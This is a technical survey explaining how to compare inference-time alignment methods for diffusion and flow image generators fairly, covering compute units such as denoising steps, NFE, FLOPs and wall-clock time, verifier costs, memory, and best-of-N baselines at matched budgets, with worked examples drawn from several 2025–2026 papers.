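# Comparing inference-time alignment methods for image generators fairly: compute budgets, prompts and random seeds

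## How image generators are steered while they sample

Inference-time alignment means getting better images from a trained image generator by changing how it samples, without training it further. Sampling is the series of computations that turns random noise and a text prompt into a picture. The change is meant to raise a chosen score, such as a model's estimate of how well the picture fits the prompt or how much people would like it. The generators are diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models. Researchers have proposed many of these sampling procedures since early 2025, and papers that compare them often disagree about which is best. Much of the disagreement arises because one procedure had more computing time, easier prompts or luckier random numbers than another, or was evaluated with the same score it had been optimising.

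### From noise to image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to real images and teaching a neural network to predict that noise. At noise level $t$, the network receives the mixture $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The mixture is all image at $t=0$ and all noise at $t=T$. Most text-to-image systems add and predict noise on a compressed array, called the latent, instead of on pixels. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished latent into a picture.

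Sampling runs the other way. The sampler draws an array of pure noise, $x_T$, and feeds it to the network together with the prompt. From the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ it computes a slightly cleaner latent, feeds that back in, and carries on until no noise remains. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, give the update of one widely used sampler, DDIM, as

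$$x_{t-1}=\alpha_{t-1}\,\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon_t}{\alpha_t}+\sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon_t .$$

The fraction estimates the clean latent by subtracting the predicted noise from the current latent and rescaling the result. The sampler then adds a smaller amount of the same noise back to this estimate. Each such update is a denoising step. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 denoising steps per picture for FLUX.1-dev, a large open model.

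Each step needs at least one forward pass through the network, and often two, because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. The sampler predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty or "negative" prompt $n$, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)].$$

Researchers count the forward passes as the number of function evaluations, or NFE.

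A flow model differs from a diffusion model mainly in what its network predicts. Under the common convention $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, the network predicts the velocity $u=\epsilon-x_0$, and the sampler moves against that velocity in small steps from $t=1$ to $t=0$. The estimate of the clean latent is $x_t-t\hat u$, where $\hat u$ is the predicted velocity. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) treats both kinds of model in one formalism, and *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts a steering method built for diffusion to flow models, so the distinction seldom matters in what follows.

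All the randomness in this process comes from the noise. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the generator as a function $M(x_T,c,n,\{z_t\})$ of the initial noise, the prompt, the negative prompt and the fresh noises $z_t$ that some samplers inject at each step, so the same four inputs give the same picture. The seed initializes the random number generator, which fixes $x_T$ and, where the sampler uses them, the $z_t$. Some noises lead to better pictures than others, and a user who dislikes a result can change the seed and try again. Inference-time alignment does this retrying systematically, or intervenes while the picture is still forming.

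Intervening requires some way of judging an unfinished picture. At any step, a program can take the guess $\hat x_0(x_t)$, which is the fraction in the DDIM update, then decode it and score it. Computing the guess takes no extra forward pass if the sampler needed that pass anyway. But the guess is crude, because it approximates the average of all the pictures that could still come out of $x_t$, and early in the run that average is a blur. If half the possible endings show a red car and half a blue one, the average shows neither, and its score may have little to do with the score of either ending. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, call this method the posterior mean approximation, because it uses the score of the average picture in place of the average score of the possible pictures. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video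 Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) addresses the early blur by running a few extra deterministic steps ahead before scoring, which sharpens the estimate but requires more forward passes.

### Verifier, evaluator and budget

The verifier is the model that scores images during sampling. Ma and colleagues define it as a function that takes an image and, optionally, its prompt, and returns one number, written here as $v(x,c)$. Common choices are ImageReward and HPSv2, both trained on human preferences between images, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text. The evaluator, $e(x,c)$, is the metric or human judgement that researchers use afterwards to report image quality.

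The same model can both steer the sampling and evaluate the results. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) steers with ImageReward and then reports ImageReward among its results, next to GenEval, a benchmark of prompt fidelity. Ma and colleagues also used an evaluator that had no part in the search, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which graded each picture from 0 to 100 on five aspects.

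The aim of an alignment method is then to return, for a prompt $c$, a picture with the highest possible $v(x,c)$ without spending more than a budget $b$, which may be a number of forward passes or a number of seconds. Many papers write down a softer aim, which is to draw pictures from a tilted version of the generator's own distribution $p$:

$$p^{*}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)\,\exp(\lambda\,v(x,c)).$$

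Sampling from $p^{*}$ amounts to maximising the expected verifier score minus a penalty, weighted by $1/\lambda$, for departing from the generator's ordinary output. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, leaving only the expected score to maximise. Li, Uehara and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Search for Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models* that practitioners keep the penalty low because they want a high score.

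### The families of methods

Best-of-N, the simplest method, draws $N$ initial noises, runs each to a finished picture, scores all $N$ with the verifier and keeps the highest-scoring one. Ma and colleagues call it random search. It works with any generator and any verifier, and because the $N$ runs never interact, they can be spread across as many machines as are available. Its weakness is that it wastes compute, since a picture that has plainly gone wrong by step 5 of 30 still gets its remaining 25 steps.

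Particle resampling is meant to save computation by dropping weak samples partway through the run. In Feynman-Kac steering, Singhal and colleagues' version, the sampler runs $k$ latents, called particles, in parallel. At a few chosen steps, it scores each particle's estimated final image and converts the score into a weight, called the potential. It then draws $k$ particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, so particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped. The potentials can take several forms, but their product over the whole run must equal $\exp(\lambda v(x_0,c))$, which guarantees that the samples approach the tilted distribution as $k$ grows.

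For images, Singhal and colleagues used four particles and 100 steps, and scored the particles five times, with 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps left. Each time except the last, the potential was $\exp(\lambda m)$, where $m$ is the best score the particle has had so far and $\lambda=10$. This setting strongly favours particles with high scores. If the four particles have best scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, each draw picks the first with a probability of about 72%, the second with 27%, the third with 1% and the last with less than 0.1%. The next set of particles will mostly be copies of the first. These copies become different pictures only because the sampler adds fresh noise in later steps.

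Tree search treats every partly denoised latent as a node and every possible next latent as its child. The full tree is too large to grow, since two children per node over 30 steps would give $2^{30}$, or about a billion, finished pictures. The algorithms differ in what they discard. Breadth-first search moves a whole set of latents forward one level at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' classical-search paper, each latent gets children in proportion to its verifier score raised to a power. Under a deterministic sampler, two children of one parent would be identical, so they also define a pruning variant, in which each parent has at most one child and the set shrinks as sampling proceeds. Their depth-first search follows a single latent until its estimated score falls below a threshold for that step. It then adds noise, which moves the latent back to an earlier level, and tries again, up to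 a fixed number of times. Hard prompts may set off many more retries than easy ones, so the compute used varies from prompt to prompt.

DSearch (Li and colleagues) keeps several paths (the beam) and samples several children for each (the tree width). As sampling proceeds, it narrows the beam and widens the tree. With a tree width of one throughout, the search reduces to best-of-N. To evaluate a node, DSearch can sample several continuations a number of steps ahead and take the maximum or mean of their scores, which again takes extra forward passes. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) stores and reuses its tree, so once the tree exists, further pictures for the same prompt need no new passes. However, its work is sequential, so it runs less well in parallel than particle resampling.

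Other methods search for a better starting noise, $x_T$, and leave the denoising steps unchanged. The zero-order search of Ma and colleagues begins with one random noise, generates pictures from several neighbours at a fixed distance from it, moves to the neighbour whose picture scores highest, and repeats. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) applies evolutionary search to the same problem. Both need only the scores. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) also needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of $x_T$ raises the score fastest. Finding the gradient requires backpropagation, which computes derivatives backwards through every operation of the sampling run. Ma and colleagues think this takes too much time and memory for most large models. Related methods optimise the numerical encoding of the prompt (DATE) or the negative prompt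 (ReNeg) in the same way.

Direct Trajectory Optimization (Zhang et al., 2026) avoids backpropagating through the denoising network by treating the noise predictions $\hat\epsilon_T,\dots,\hat\epsilon_1$ as the variables to optimize. The gradient then passes only through the verifier, the decoder and the sampler's arithmetic. After each gradient step, the method runs the network again and, in the noisier half of the schedule, moves the predictions part of the way back towards the network's output. Without this correction, the latents can drift to values the generator would never produce, where the verifier's score rises but the image gets worse.

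Gradient guidance also climbs the verifier's slope, but within a single run. At each guided step the sampler scores the estimated picture and nudges the latent in the direction that raises the score. Leaving out the decoder, that direction is

$$\nabla_{x_t}v(\hat x_0,c)=\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\Big(I-\sigma_t\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon_t}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial v}{\partial\hat x_0}.$$

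The derivative of $\hat\epsilon_t$ takes the most computation because it requires a backward pass through the denoising network. The verifier must also be differentiable, which excludes some scores that best-of-N can use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and fairly small model, Singhal and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds for an ordinary image and 20 seconds for a guided one. Xie and colleagues put gradient-based optimisation of a single image at several minutes or more on current transformer-based generators.

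### What each family consumes

The table shows the compute used per returned picture. $T$ is the number of denoising steps in one run, $N$ is the number of pictures, particles or paths, and $K$ is the number of steps that use the verifier. $M$ is the number of candidates per path or per iteration, and $I$ is the number of iterations. Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of forward passes.

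| Family | Forward passes | Backward passes through the network | Verifier calls | Random draws | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $NT$ | none | $N$ | $N$ initial noises, plus any step noises | one run at a time is enough |
| Particle resampling | $NT$ | none | $NK$ | as best-of-N, plus $N$ draws at each resampling | all $N$ latents |
| Tree search | up to about $NMT$; depth-first varies by prompt | none | one per scored node | initial noises, one noise per child, new noise at each backtrack | all live paths, or the stored tree |
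| Noise search without gradients | $IMT$ | none | $IM$ | a starting noise or population, plus random changes to it | as for ordinary sampling |
| Noise optimisation with gradients | $IT$ | $IT$ | $I$, each with its own backward pass | one initial noise, plus any step noises | intermediate values of the whole run, or extra passes to recompute them |
| Gradient guidance | $T$ | $K$ | $K$, each with its own backward pass | one initial noise, plus any step noises | intermediate values of one step |

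Methods with equal settings can therefore use different amounts of compute. If one run has 100 denoising steps, best-of-4 and Feynman-Kac steering with four particles both take 400. But best-of-4 decodes and scores four images, while Feynman-Kac steering, on the schedule above, decodes and scores twenty. This difference can matter when the verifier is a large vision-language model, but it hardly matters when the verifier is small.

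In the main experiments on Direct Trajectory Optimization, Zhang and colleagues give their method ten optimisation steps and best-of-N ten images, and describe the match as fair. According to their algorithm, the optimiser runs the full denoising schedule eleven times, once to start and once per optimisation step, and adds ten backward passes through the verifier and decoder. Best-of-10 runs the schedule ten times with no backward passes. (The paper examines running time separately.) Best-of-10 also chooses among ten independent initial noises while the optimiser has only one, so even when both use the same seed, a poor first draw seriously handicaps the optimiser but matters little to best-of-10.

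### The quantity a comparison estimates

A claim that method A is better than method B is incomplete until it names a set of prompts $P$, a budget $b$ and an evaluator $e$. Write $x_A(c,\omega;b)$ for the picture that A returns for prompt $c$ when it may spend $b$ and the random numbers come out as $\omega$. A fair comparison estimates

$$\Delta(b)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\,e(x_A(c,\omega;b),c)-e(x_B(c,\omega;b),c)\,\big],$$

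the expected difference in evaluator score between the two methods, over a stated set of prompts, at a stated budget. The expectation covers all the random numbers the methods might have drawn, so the result from a single seed is one noisy reading of $\Delta$. The verifier does not appear in the formula, because it belongs to the methods and affects $\Delta$ only through the pictures they return. Two careful teams that choose a different $P$, $b$ or $e$ are estimating different quantities, and they can find opposite signs without either having made a mistake.

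## Counting what a run costs

The budget $b$ in that difference needs a unit. Researchers measure it in denoising steps, function evaluations, floating-point operations or seconds, and some also report memory. Each unit covers a different part of the work, so two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another.

### Denoising steps and function evaluations

Denoising steps are the easiest to count. Dividing a method's total steps by the steps in one ordinary sample gives the compute multiplier, which is 8 for best-of-8 however many steps each sample takes. The count treats all steps as requiring equal compute and leaves out the work between them, including decoding and scoring. It is adequate for comparing two methods that use the same generator, sampler and image size and score equally often.

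NFE exceeds the number of steps when the sampler uses classifier-free guidance, or when its solver (the rule that turns predictions into a step) needs more than one prediction. Heun's method, for example, takes a trial step, predicts again at the point it has reached, and then takes the real step with the average of the two predictions. For a flow model and a step of size $h$,

$$x'=x_t-h\,u(x_t,t),\qquad x_{t-h}=x_t-\tfrac{h}{2}\big[u(x_t,t)+u(x',t-h)\big].$$

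The network has to run a second time because $x'$ is a new input. An image made in 50 steps can therefore have any of these counts:

| Solver | NFE without guidance | NFE with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction per step | 50 | 100 |
| Heun's method | 100 | 200 |

Some versions of Heun's method skip the second prediction on the last step, so 50 steps take 99 passes, or 198 with guidance. Software often runs the prompted and unprompted predictions together as a batch of two, so a program that counts calls to the network may record 50 where a paper reports 100. Developers have trained some generators to take the guidance strength as an input, and these need only one pass per step.

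Published budgets for the same model follow different conventions. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts 100 NFE for each FLUX.1-dev image, from 50 steps with two passes each. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) lists Ma and colleagues' best FLUX.1-dev result at 2,880 NFE for 96 images, or 30 per image. A budget of 2,000 NFE covers 20 images at the first rate and 66 at the second. If both sets of results are plotted on one NFE axis, points at the same NFE represent candidate pools that differ more than threefold in size.

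The unit changes again for autoregressive generators, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. Infinity, the generator that Riise and colleagues use, produces an image at 13 successive scales, from coarse to fine, with one pass, and so one NFE, per scale. Their beam search makes and scores 195 complete images with 1,365 NFE, while random search needs 2,535, and they report this as a 46% efficiency gain. The search saves passes by reusing the early scales that several candidates share. The saving in computation must be smaller than 46%, because those early scales have the fewest tokens and all 195 images still go through the finest scale, which takes the most computation.

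### Floating-point operations

Networks of different sizes can be compared by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications they perform. A forward pass through a transformer takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, needs about six times as many operations per token as the 2-billion-parameter Infinity model. Riise and colleagues acknowledge that equal NFE does not mean equal FLOPs across the two architectures, but they still use NFE for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

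A FLOP count also reflects passes that are only partly carried out. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) generates many low-compute drafts and finishes only the best one. To make a draft, its sampler stops early, skips some of the network's layers and replaces some layer outputs with extrapolations from earlier steps. A pass that skips a third of its layers still counts as one function evaluation, but it needs only about two thirds of the arithmetic. NFE also leaves out the backward passes that gradient methods need. This is a larger omission, since a backward pass takes, as a rule of thumb, about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. The eightfold slowdown that Singhal and colleagues measured for gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not show up in an NFE count.

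A FLOP count is still a poor guide to how long a run takes. Graphics processors (GPUs) spend part of their time moving numbers in and out of memory, and the same arithmetic can take longer in many small batches than in a few large ones. If the verifier is a commercial model accessed through an online interface, outsiders cannot count its operations.

### A ledger of prices

A more complete account lists each kind of work with its own price:

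$$C=n_f\,p_f+n_b\,p_b+n_d\,p_d+n_v\,p_v .$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of forward passes, $n_b$ the number of backward passes, $n_d$ the number of image decodings and $n_v$ the number of verifier calls. Each $p$ is the seconds, FLOPs or money that one such operation takes. NFE is the case where $p_f=1$ and the other three $p$ values are zero. Data transfer, or a language model that rewrites prompts, needs its own term.

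Take 8 candidates with 50 steps each, at 0.1 s per step, including any guidance, and 0.5 s to decode and score one image. Best-of-8 takes

$$400\times 0.1+8\times 0.5=44\ \text{s}.$$

Now let a guided search run the same 8 candidates but score all of them at 10 checkpoints along the way, the last of them at the end. It takes

$$400\times 0.1+80\times 0.5=80\ \text{s}.$$

The search and best-of-N both use 400 denoising steps, so they match in NFE but not in running time. The search takes 80 s, while best-of-N takes 5.5 s to generate and score each image. Best-of-N could therefore process 14 images in the time the search needs, so the search is worth using only if it beats best-of-14.

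The extra time depends on how the price of scoring compares with the price of generating. Let $r$ be the time to decode and score one image divided by the time to generate it, and let the search score every candidate $K$ times. The search then takes

$$\frac{1+Kr}{1+r}$$

times as long as best-of-N with the same number of candidates. In the example $r$ is 0.1 and the ratio is 1.8. With $r=0.005$ it would be 1.04, and NFE would be a perfectly good measure. Rawal and colleagues found real cases where the extra time was enough to reverse a ranking.

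The number of verifier calls needs the same care as the number of passes, because one call may score a single image or compare two. Flash-BoN first scores each draft separately. It keeps the better half, compares neighbours in the resulting ranking, halves the pool again and compares every remaining pair. With the default settings, 32 drafts need 32 single scores, 24 comparisons between neighbours and 28 comparisons in the final round, for a total of 84 calls. Comparing every pair from the start would take 496. Rawal and colleagues give a rough figure of one and a half calls per draft, or 48 here, which is well below the 84 that their own settings imply.

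Some computation is needed only once for each generator. Rawal and colleagues, for example, search for the best combination of shortcuts with 200 rounds of optimisation on 120 prompts. This search adds very little compute per image for a service that generates millions of images, but a noticeable amount for a user who wants fifty.

### What verifiers cost

The time a verifier call takes varies widely. Riise and colleagues timed four verifiers on images from Infinity-2B, which takes 800 ms to generate each image. CLIPScore took 14 ms, an aesthetic predictor 19 ms, ImageReward 25 ms, and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, 500 ms. LLaVA-OneVision was also clearly the best of the four at recognising spatial relations, so the slowest verifier may be the right choice for some prompts.

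The slow verifier also shrinks the advantage of their beam search. Both searches score 195 images, which takes LLaVA-OneVision about 98 s. At 800 ms per image, random search takes another 156 s to generate them. Even if the beam search saved 46% of that generation time, its total time would be only 28% lower than random search's.

Kim and colleagues used a far slower verifier. Their method, PRIS, rewrites the prompt partway through, based on which parts of it the images repeatedly fail to match. To find those parts, a vision-language model splits the prompt into separate statements, captions the image, checks each statement against the caption and generates a follow-up question wherever the caption is inconclusive. On one H100 GPU, this takes 41 s per image, while FLUX.1-dev takes 13 s to generate the image.

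The table applies the formula above to these measurements. It shows how much longer a search with ten checkpoints would take than best-of-N with the same candidates and the same verifier. Decoding at the checkpoints would add to these figures. (The last two rows are hypothetical, since PRIS checks only finished images and videos.)

| Verifier and generator | Time to score | Time to generate | $r$ | Search time relative to best-of-N |
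|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, Infinity-2B | 14 ms | 800 ms | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| ImageReward, Infinity-2B | 25 ms | 800 ms | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Infinity-2B | 500 ms | 800 ms | 0.63 | 4.5 |
| PRIS verifier, Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | 100 s | 105 s | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| PRIS verifier, FLUX.1-dev | 41 s | 13 s | 3.2 | 7.8 |

In their main image experiment, Kim and colleagues gave PRIS and best-of-N 2,000 NFE each, enough for 20 images. Generating 20 images takes 260 s and the PRIS verifier adds 820 s, so PRIS took about four times as long as the baseline's generation alone. PRIS scored 0.854 and best-of-N 0.783 on VQAScore, a measure of prompt fidelity that also guided the selection.

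They then repeated the comparison at matched time, with 40 images (4,000 NFE) for best-of-N and 10 images (1,000 NFE) for PRIS. Best-of-N takes $40\times13=520$ s to generate its images, and PRIS takes $10\times(13+41)=540$ s to generate and check its images. Kim and colleagues describe this match as including verifiers, but the 520 s leave out the time best-of-N needs to score its images. If scoring takes half a second per image, the two totals are equal, and if it takes longer, best-of-N had the larger budget. The totals also leave out the time PRIS needs to rewrite the prompt, which is probably small next to ten checks of 41 s each. PRIS still scored higher, 0.834 to 0.790, but its lead shrank from 0.071 to 0.044, so a good part of the original gain came from time that NFE did not count.

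### Verifiers that skip the decoder

Some of this computation is avoidable. A standard verifier takes an image as input, so the system has to decode the latent into pixels, which the verifier's image encoder then encodes again. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier, VHS, that avoids both steps. It takes the activations from layer 7 of the generator's 20-layer transformer and passes them through a small adapter to a language model, which judges whether the image fits the prompt. Only the winning candidate goes through the remaining layers and the decoder.

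The generator in these experiments, SANA-Sprint, makes an image in a single denoising step, so any work after that step takes up a large share of the run time. On an A100 GPU, generating and scoring one candidate takes 277 ms with a standard verifier and 102 ms with VHS, or 63% less. However, the 102 ms does not include producing the final image. Measured total times with VHS are 363, 565 and 767 ms for best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-6, which fit 101 ms per candidate plus 161 ms to produce the selected image. With this final step included, VHS saves 34% of the standard verifier's time for best-of-2 and 54% for best-of-6.

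The same arithmetic gives the price of decoding. Bucciarelli and colleagues also tested a verifier that works from the generator's final latent. Its totals fit 138 ms per candidate plus 125 ms once, and the only work left for its winner is decoding. Decoding would then account for about 45% of the standard verifier's 277 ms, which makes it the main thing that latent verifiers save. (The 51% saving in FLOPs in the paper's abstract belongs to this final-latent verifier. The corresponding figure for VHS is 63%.)

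Bucciarelli and colleagues then gave each verifier the same amount of time, so faster verifiers could choose from more candidates. The table shows GenEval accuracy averaged over five seeds.

| Time budget | Standard verifier | VHS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) | +2.7 points |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) | +1.7 points |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) | +0.5 points |

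The advantage nearly disappears at the largest budget, where going from 9 to 15 candidates gained VHS only 0.4 points. How well a verifier chooses also matters. The final-latent verifier could choose from 7 candidates in 1,100 ms but reached only 74.7% because it picked worse ones.

Results on another one-step generator, a distilled version of PixArt-α, were mixed. VHS roughly halved the verification time, from 145 to 76 ms. At matched budgets it was about half a point ahead in the middle of the range and slightly behind at both ends. The final-latent verifier was slower than the standard one, at 165 ms, because this generator's latent gives the language model 4,096 visual tokens instead of 1,024. A latent verifier is also specific to its generator. VHS still worked after light fine-tuning of SANA-Sprint, but it would need retraining for a substantially different architecture.

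### When verification costs almost nothing

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, found by contrast that verification took a negligible share of the running time in every configuration they measured. They therefore count each generated token and each verifier call as one NFE and consider this a fair measure. Best-of-N with $T$ tokens per image then uses $NT+N$ NFEs.

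Their conditions explain the result. Most of their verifiers are small and took between 21 and 59 ms on 256 × 256 pixel images. Even the slowest, which finds and outlines the objects named in the prompt, took 181 ms. The generator was slow by comparison, since it was an autoregressive model with 3.4 billion parameters that produces up to 256 tokens one after another. In the ledger's terms, $p_v$ was low and each image required many forward passes.

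Decoding was a different matter. The system's decoder is itself a flow model that takes several steps to turn tokens into pixels. Beam search scores partial images, and every score requires a decoding. With 5 beams, 10 candidates per beam and 9 search steps, Gao and colleagues' formula gives

$$256\times5+9\times5\times10=1{,}730\ \text{NFE}.$$

The second term counts 450 verifier calls, but no term counts the 450 decodings that go with them. Token generation took most of the measured running time in best-of-N, while decoding became the largest part of beam search's running time as the number of search steps grew. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that NFE does not fully capture running time and point out that a one-step decoder would remove much of the decoding overhead. Their data support the claim that verifier calls took little time, but not the use of NFE to compare best-of-N with beam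 search, because beam search decodes far more often.

The findings are compatible once decoding is counted separately. Verification takes a negligible share of the compute when a small scoring model checks the output of a slow generator a few times. It takes a large share when the verifier is a large vision-language model, the generator needs only one or a few steps, or the search scores many unfinished images. Verification time also varies between laboratories. ImageReward took 25 ms per image in Riise and colleagues' tests and 59 ms in Gao and colleagues', so researchers should time the verifier on the system that runs the experiment.

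### Running time and waiting time

A wall-clock budget removes the need to work out how much compute each operation takes. Rawal and colleagues give every method the same number of seconds per prompt, including generation, verification and data transfer, so the budget covers even operations that a list might omit. But the result depends on the machine and the implementation. Rawal and colleagues used H200 GPUs, Bucciarelli and colleagues an A100 and Kim and colleagues an H100, so their times are not directly comparable. The counts in the ledger do carry over between machines. If a paper reports both these counts and the compute per operation, readers can work out what a run would require on their own hardware.

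Software affects running time as much as hardware does. A baseline that recomputes results it could have stored will look slow even if the method itself is fast. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, made sure their best-of-N baseline stored and reused such results before they timed it. The first run after loading a model is also often slow, so Bucciarelli and colleagues averaged ten runs after a warm-up.

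Park and colleagues' own method, GridAR, works with autoregressive models that draw a picture from top to bottom. It generates four partial images, discards those that can no longer satisfy the prompt and continues from the rest. With four candidates, it generates about as many tokens as best-of-4 but took 36.5 s, compared with 23.9 s for best-of-4 and 49.1 s for best-of-8. Part of the extra time over best-of-4 is verification, although GridAR limits this by placing four partial images on one canvas and checking them in a single call. Guidance probably adds time too. GridAR rewrites the prompt along the way, and its default settings then combine three predictions per token (with no prompt, the original prompt and the rewritten one) instead of the usual two, which does not change the token count.

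The 36.5 s also include the delay in reaching GPT-4.1, the verifier, over the internet. This delay adds to the user's wait, but the local GPU could work on someone else's image in the meantime. GPT-4.1 also performs computation of its own on remote machines. Waiting time therefore differs from total work, and the difference grows when candidates run in parallel.

Suppose eight GPUs each process one candidate from the worked example. Best-of-8 then takes 5.5 s instead of 44 s, but still uses 44 GPU-seconds. The search with ten checkpoints takes 10 s and uses 80 GPU-seconds. If it prunes candidates, it may take longer, because it cannot drop any until all eight scores have arrived, so the GPUs wait for the slowest. The fair baseline also changes. On one GPU, best-of-N could finish 14 images in the time the search takes. On eight GPUs, it can finish only 8 in 10 s, because each GPU has time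 for one image and most of another, but it could finish 16 in 11 s.

Methods whose steps depend on each other gain much less from extra machines. The trajectory optimiser of Zhang and colleagues must finish each run before starting the next, so its eleven runs take eleven times as long as one, however many GPUs are free. A user who wants a picture quickly and a company that pays by the GPU-hour can therefore reasonably prefer different methods.

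### Memory

Memory matters mainly as a limit, because a run that needs more than the GPU has will either crash or lose time moving data to and from the computer's main memory. Large verifiers take up much of the GPU's memory. Riise and colleagues measured 15.3 GB for LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 1.6 GB for CLIPScore. The 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1-dev take 24 GB at two bytes each, so keeping it loaded alongside LLaVA-OneVision requires almost 40 GB before sampling begins.

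Processing several candidates together also raises peak memory. In Bucciarelli and colleagues' tests, it rose from 13.8 GB for one candidate to 22.2 GB for six with the standard verifier, and from 11.8 to 12.6 GB with VHS, which decodes only the winner. The standard verifier's running times are exact multiples of 277 ms, as if the candidates had run one after another, but its rising memory suggests that the GPU held several at once. A system that processed candidates one at a time could probably stay near 13.8 GB without taking longer.

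Flash-BoN stores the state of each draft so that it can later resume the best one, and it moves these states to main memory to free GPU memory. The transfer involves no forward passes, so it adds nothing to the NFE, but Rawal and colleagues include it in their timings.

Runs with equal NFE can also differ in peak memory. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, note that many methods keep memory use constant throughout sampling. They drop this restriction to try many seeds early and discard most of them. For example, running 24 candidates for 10 steps and then 4 candidates for 40 steps takes 400 steps in total, the same as best-of-8 with 50 steps each, but the first phase has three times as many candidates. The latents add little memory, since a typical one for a 1,024-pixel image, with 16 channels of 128 × 128 numbers, takes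 about half a megabyte. Most of the extra memory goes to the network's intermediate results when many candidates run at once. On a small GPU, the 24 candidates can be processed a few at a time to avoid this, but that usually takes longer.

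## Comparing methods at the same budget

A method that takes four times the compute of an ordinary sample has to beat best-of-4, because the same compute could be used to generate four images and keep the best. Comparing the method with a single image credits it with gains that the extra compute would have produced anyway. On SDXL, a widely used open diffusion model, Guimarães and Perona measured GenEval scores of 0.529 for single images, 0.627 for Feynman-Kac steering with four particles, and 0.629 for best-of-4. Steering gained almost ten points over single images, but no more than best-of-4 did.

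### What extra images gain on their own

Suppose the verifier's scores for independent images of one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ images scores below $\mu+\sigma z$ only if all $N$ do, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, $N\varphi(z)\Phi(z)^{N-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The expected score of the image that best-of-N returns is therefore

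$$\mu+\sigma e_N,\qquad e_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz .$$

For $N=2$, integration by parts turns this into $2\int\varphi(z)^2dz=1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. Numerical integration gives the rest:

| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_N$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

Simply choosing the best of four images thus raises the expected score by about one standard deviation, and choosing the best of eight raises it by 1.42. Each doubling adds less than the last. The gain is smaller on a separate evaluator. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, it is $\rho\,\sigma_e e_N$, where $\sigma_e$ is the evaluator's standard deviation and $e_N$ is the gain in standard deviations on the score used for selection.

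The $\sigma$ in this formula is the spread in scores between seeds for one prompt, not the difference in difficulty between prompts. If a generator produces nearly the same image from every seed, best-of-N has little to choose from. *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that more heavily scaled models produce less varied images for the same prompt. The results of Guimarães and Perona fit this. Best-of-4 raised the ImageReward score by 0.81 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 0.67 on SDXL and by only 0.29 on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Dividing by 1.03 gives spreads of roughly 0.79, 0.65 and 0.28. A gain of 0.3 would therefore match best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but be less than half of what best-of-4 achieves on SDXL.

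### Eight samplers at the cost of four images

Guimarães and Perona's own method, Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP), starts with more noises than it can afford to finish. At a compute multiplier of 4, it runs eight candidates for the first quarter of the denoising steps, keeps the four with the highest verifier scores until the halfway point, and then finishes two. The verifier picks the better of these two. As fractions of a full run, the total is

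$$8\times\tfrac14+4\times\tfrac14+2\times\tfrac12=4,$$

the same number of denoising steps as four full images. With 64 steps per image, that is 128 + 64 + 64 = 256.

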